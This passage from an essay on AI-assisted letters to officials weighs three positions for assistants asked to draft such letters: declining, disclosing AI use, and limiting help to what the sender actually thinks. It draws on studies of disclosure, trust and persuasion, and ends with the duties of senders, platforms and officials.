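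The roofer's careful sentence might therefore still reduce the agency's trust in him. Other evidence suggests that readers tolerate light help. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 261 people in Japan. Participants rated a text's author, learned what percentage of the text AI had supposedly written or edited, and rated the author again. AI had in fact written all the texts, and the percentages, which ranged from 0 to 100, were invented, so the quality of the writing could not explain the differences. The higher the percentage, the more the ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. But in 183 of their 929 usable comments, participants described the AI help as appropriate or said it made no difference, and 68 percent of those comments were about texts with a stated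 percentage below 50.

Disclosing AI use damaged trust in the author most in personal messages, such as letters of thanks or encouragement. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter that was supposedly only 10 percent AI-written. Constituent letters often combine an argument with a personal appeal, so disclosure could damage trust in the appeal much more than in the argument.

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to hurt readers' view of its author more than it weakens the message's persuasiveness. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about who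 wrote it. The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that effect by 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the participants had not ignored it.

These findings are compatible, because Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person and Gallegos and colleagues measured agreement with a policy. The policy messages were logical and based on evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label might do more damage to AI text that sounds personal. None of these experiments tested officials reading their mail, but they suggest that disclosure would weaken the roofer's comment only a little if he relied on facts about heat, and more if he asked the agency to take his word for what happened to him.

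A label can also fail to help readers tell true claims from false ones. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports two experiments with more than 4,000 people. Labeling a news story "AI-generated" lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. An official who reacted the same way would discount the roofer's accurate comment as heavily as an invented one.

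### Why honest senders may lose out

If staff give less weight to letters that disclose AI drafting, voluntary disclosure penalizes senders who tell the truth. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, AI drafted 600 of them, and 200 of those 600 senders disclose it. AI also drafted 400 of the other 800 letters, so staff who assumed that people wrote all the undisclosed letters would be wrong about half of them.

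Staying silent is also risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. But if exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a sender who cares only about trust does better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. For a short letter the chance is probably far lower, because detectors miss so much AI text. The consultant has even less reason to disclose, since the 5,000 letters work only if nobody knows where they came from.

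Writers may also become more inclined to say they didn't use AI. In Nakano's experiment, some participants thought better of an author after learning that AI had written none of the text. A forger could easily add "I wrote this myself" to every letter.

Constituents might also ask why they should disclose AI use when politicians don't. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier on British parliamentary written statements and Swedish parliamentary motions. It flagged at least one paragraph as AI-written in 15.5 percent of the British texts from early 2026 and 9.4 percent of the Swedish texts from the 2025–26 session, compared with 2.4 percent of British texts from 2021 and 1.0 percent of Swedish texts from the 2021–22 session. Nearly all of the earlier flags must be false alarms. The researchers searched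 for words such as "ChatGPT" and found no text that disclosed AI use.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, has non-binding guidelines recommending that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. In the United States, *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the punctuation of congressional press releases had changed rapidly, and raised but did not answer the question of whether officials should disclose AI assistance. Officials have a stronger duty to disclose than constituents do, because they write with public authority and usually have paid staff who could write for them. An office that asks constituents about AI should at least state how it uses AI to reply.

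For a campaign, naming the organiser is more useful than mentioning AI, and it doesn't single out supporters who needed help with writing.

An assistant can also tell the person it is helping what it added. After drafting the letter about potholes, it could point out that it added a claim about the council's repair budget and a sentence about a damaged tyre. The driver can then remove anything false, and officials have no reason to trust the driver less. A list of additions would probably help the driver catch false facts more than it would help them keep their own opinions, since warnings about a slanted assistant didn't stop people's opinions from shifting.

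### Limiting help to what one person thinks

The third position is that an assistant should help people say what they think, and refuse when it can tell that the letter would deceive the official about who is speaking. On this view, a letter misleads an official if the named person didn't agree to it or if it misstates what that person thinks and knows. An assistant can do a lot to make a draft accurate and a little to ensure consent.

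Schneier on Security comes close to this view. The essay supports AI that makes it easier for citizens to share their experiences with legislators, but opposes lobbyists passing off multiple AI-written letters as the opinions of individuals. It distinguishes the two uses by power, because the first helps ordinary citizens and the second helps corporate interests misrepresent the public. But consent and fidelity are better tests for an assistant to apply than power, because a small residents' group can forge letters and a large company can send an honest one under its own name.

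The assistant should begin by asking for the user's reasons. Corpus and colleagues estimate that access to Change.org's tool, which could generate a petition from a short description, lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, or 49 percent. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23 percent. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where people had mostly used plain ones such as "stop" and "let". If a driver has nothing to add to a complaint about potholes, the assistant should write a two-sentence letter rather than stretch it to a page.

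One objection to questioning users before drafting their letters is that it is patronising. A human secretary told to write an angry letter would write one, and citizens don't have to justify their opinions to software. The assistant can meet most of this objection by asking a driver one open question, such as "Is there a particular road or incident you want to mention?", and accepting "no" as an answer. A question like "How has this damaged your car?" invites the driver to invent damage. The merger campaign's question to Antell about hardship had the same fault.

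The assistant should also not invent personal facts. If an example would improve a draft, the assistant can suggest that the user add one. It should take similar care with claims about law or history because, as Schneier and Sanders note, people may be relying on an assistant for statements they can't reasonably check. An unsupported claim that a council is breaking the law is as risky as an invented personal detail. The assistant should give the user a source for such a claim or leave it out.

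Some users will lie to the assistant, so these rules can't stop forgery. The man who wants the letter about the building plan can claim to be the neighbour, and the consultant can ask for one letter at a time. But the rules can prevent mistakes that honest users don't notice and make deceiving officials a little more work, without making it harder for the roofer to get help.

The user should see and approve the final text before it goes out, even when an agent submits the form. A user who approves without reading has still agreed to send the letter, but the assistant can make reading more likely by keeping the letter short.

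When a user requests many variations of a letter, the assistant should ask what they are for. The tenants' association's letters could honestly differ because its members' circumstances did, but the consultant's versions differ only to hide their common source. The assistant should refuse to write the consultant's versions and could offer a single letter with a list of signatories. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) suggests that federal agencies welcome one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of separate copies, so a campaign with genuine supporters would lose little by sending a single letter.

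Limiting help doesn't address one harm, the burden on officials. If 10,000 people each get an accurate letter about a clinic, staff still have 10,000 letters to read. Someone who cares mainly about that burden could accept every measure here and still prefer declining. But declining wouldn't remove the burden either, as long as other tools are available, and an office can sort faithful letters by what their writers want without being misled.

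### The five requests compared

| Request | Declining | Disclosing | Limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer's comment on heat | Refuse | Help, and mention the help with English | Help, and check the meaning with him |
| One-line angry letter | Refuse | Write it, and state that AI supplied the reasons | Ask for his or her reasons; if there are none, keep it short |
| Charity's template | Refuse | Write it, naming the charity and mentioning AI | Write one fixed text, with room for supporters' own words |
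| Consultant's 5,000 variations | Refuse | Write them only if each names the campaign and mentions AI | Refuse, and offer one text with signatures |
| Letter in the neighbour's name | Refuse | Refuse, because a label doesn't supply consent | Refuse unless the neighbour takes part |

Under all three positions, the assistant would not write the letter in the neighbour's name as the man first requests it. It should ask whether she knows about the letter, since she may have asked him to type it because she has arthritis. If he says she knows, the assistant can draft the letter for her to read and send herself. This protects her even if he is lying, provided she is the one who reads and sends it.

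Supporters of disclosure and supporters of refusal nearly agree about a consultant who asks an assistant for 5,000 versions of a letter. A supporter of disclosure would allow them if each one named the campaign, but a consultant who accepted that condition would have no reason to want 5,000 different versions. The consultant could also delete the campaign's name before sending the letters, so refusing to write the variations is safer than relying on disclosure.

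The options differ most in the roofer's case. Declining to help him in order to protect the value of comments as evidence seems self-defeating, because it would deny the agency a fact about ladders that it might not get from anyone else. Disclosing the help would do little harm to the agency but might harm him, so I would leave that choice to him unless the agency asks.

The charity's template is an ordinary form letter, so it is less controversial than it looks. If the charity has checked the facts, it matters little whether staff or an AI drafted it. Disclosing the use of AI adds almost nothing once the letter names the charity.

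The angry letter is harder, because the driver has a real grievance and has asked for a strong tone. Softening it to "mildly concerned" would misrepresent the driver as much as inventing an accident would. If the driver hasn't given reasons, a supporter of disclosure would let the assistant supply them and tell the MP it had done so, while a supporter of limiting would have it ask the driver first. Asking is better for the MP, who gets either a real reason or a letter that is plainly an opinion without reasons. If the driver insists on a longer letter, the assistant can suggest general arguments for the driver to approve, but not experiences.

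### Who should be responsible for what

No single party knows enough to fulfill the whole duty, so it makes sense to give each part to whoever knows the relevant facts and can act on them.

The sender knows whether the letter is true and whether it states their view, so the sender should be responsible for reading it. That responsibility is fair only if the assistant has made the text easy to check. The assistant can distinguish the facts the user supplied from those it added, and should keep the two separate. If a user requests letters in the names of 500 other people, the assistant cannot tell whether those people have agreed.

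An advocacy platform can know whether someone approved a message, because it runs the page where people approve them. It should record the exact text each person approved and when, much as Rajasthan's petition-typists keep a register. If someone later denies sending a letter, the platform can produce the record or admit that it has none. The records need protection because they would list people's political opinions, and officials should see an entry only when they have a reason to check it. The organiser that hires the platform should put its own name on the campaign.

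Officials have duties too. When AI-written stories swamped the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld in 2023, it temporarily stopped taking submissions. An agency can't close a docket just because the comments are inconvenient. It can explain what kind of comment would help, as the Administrative Conference recommends, so that people and their assistants have more specific instructions to follow. *AI could shore up democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) argues that software for summarising comments should identify individual points of view and show them to lawmakers. Done well, that would keep the roofer's point about ladders from being recorded only as "supports the rule".

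Software that sorts mail may treat a letter differently because it discloses AI use. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), language models rated research papers that came with different statements about AI use. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. Naming an AI as the author lowered them for every model, by 0.22 to 4.12 points depending on the model and the review method. If mail-sorting software behaved the same way, the roofer's sentence about help with his English would be harmless, but a clumsier "written by AI" might lower his comment's ranking. An office can test for this before using such software by running the same letters through it with and without a disclosure.
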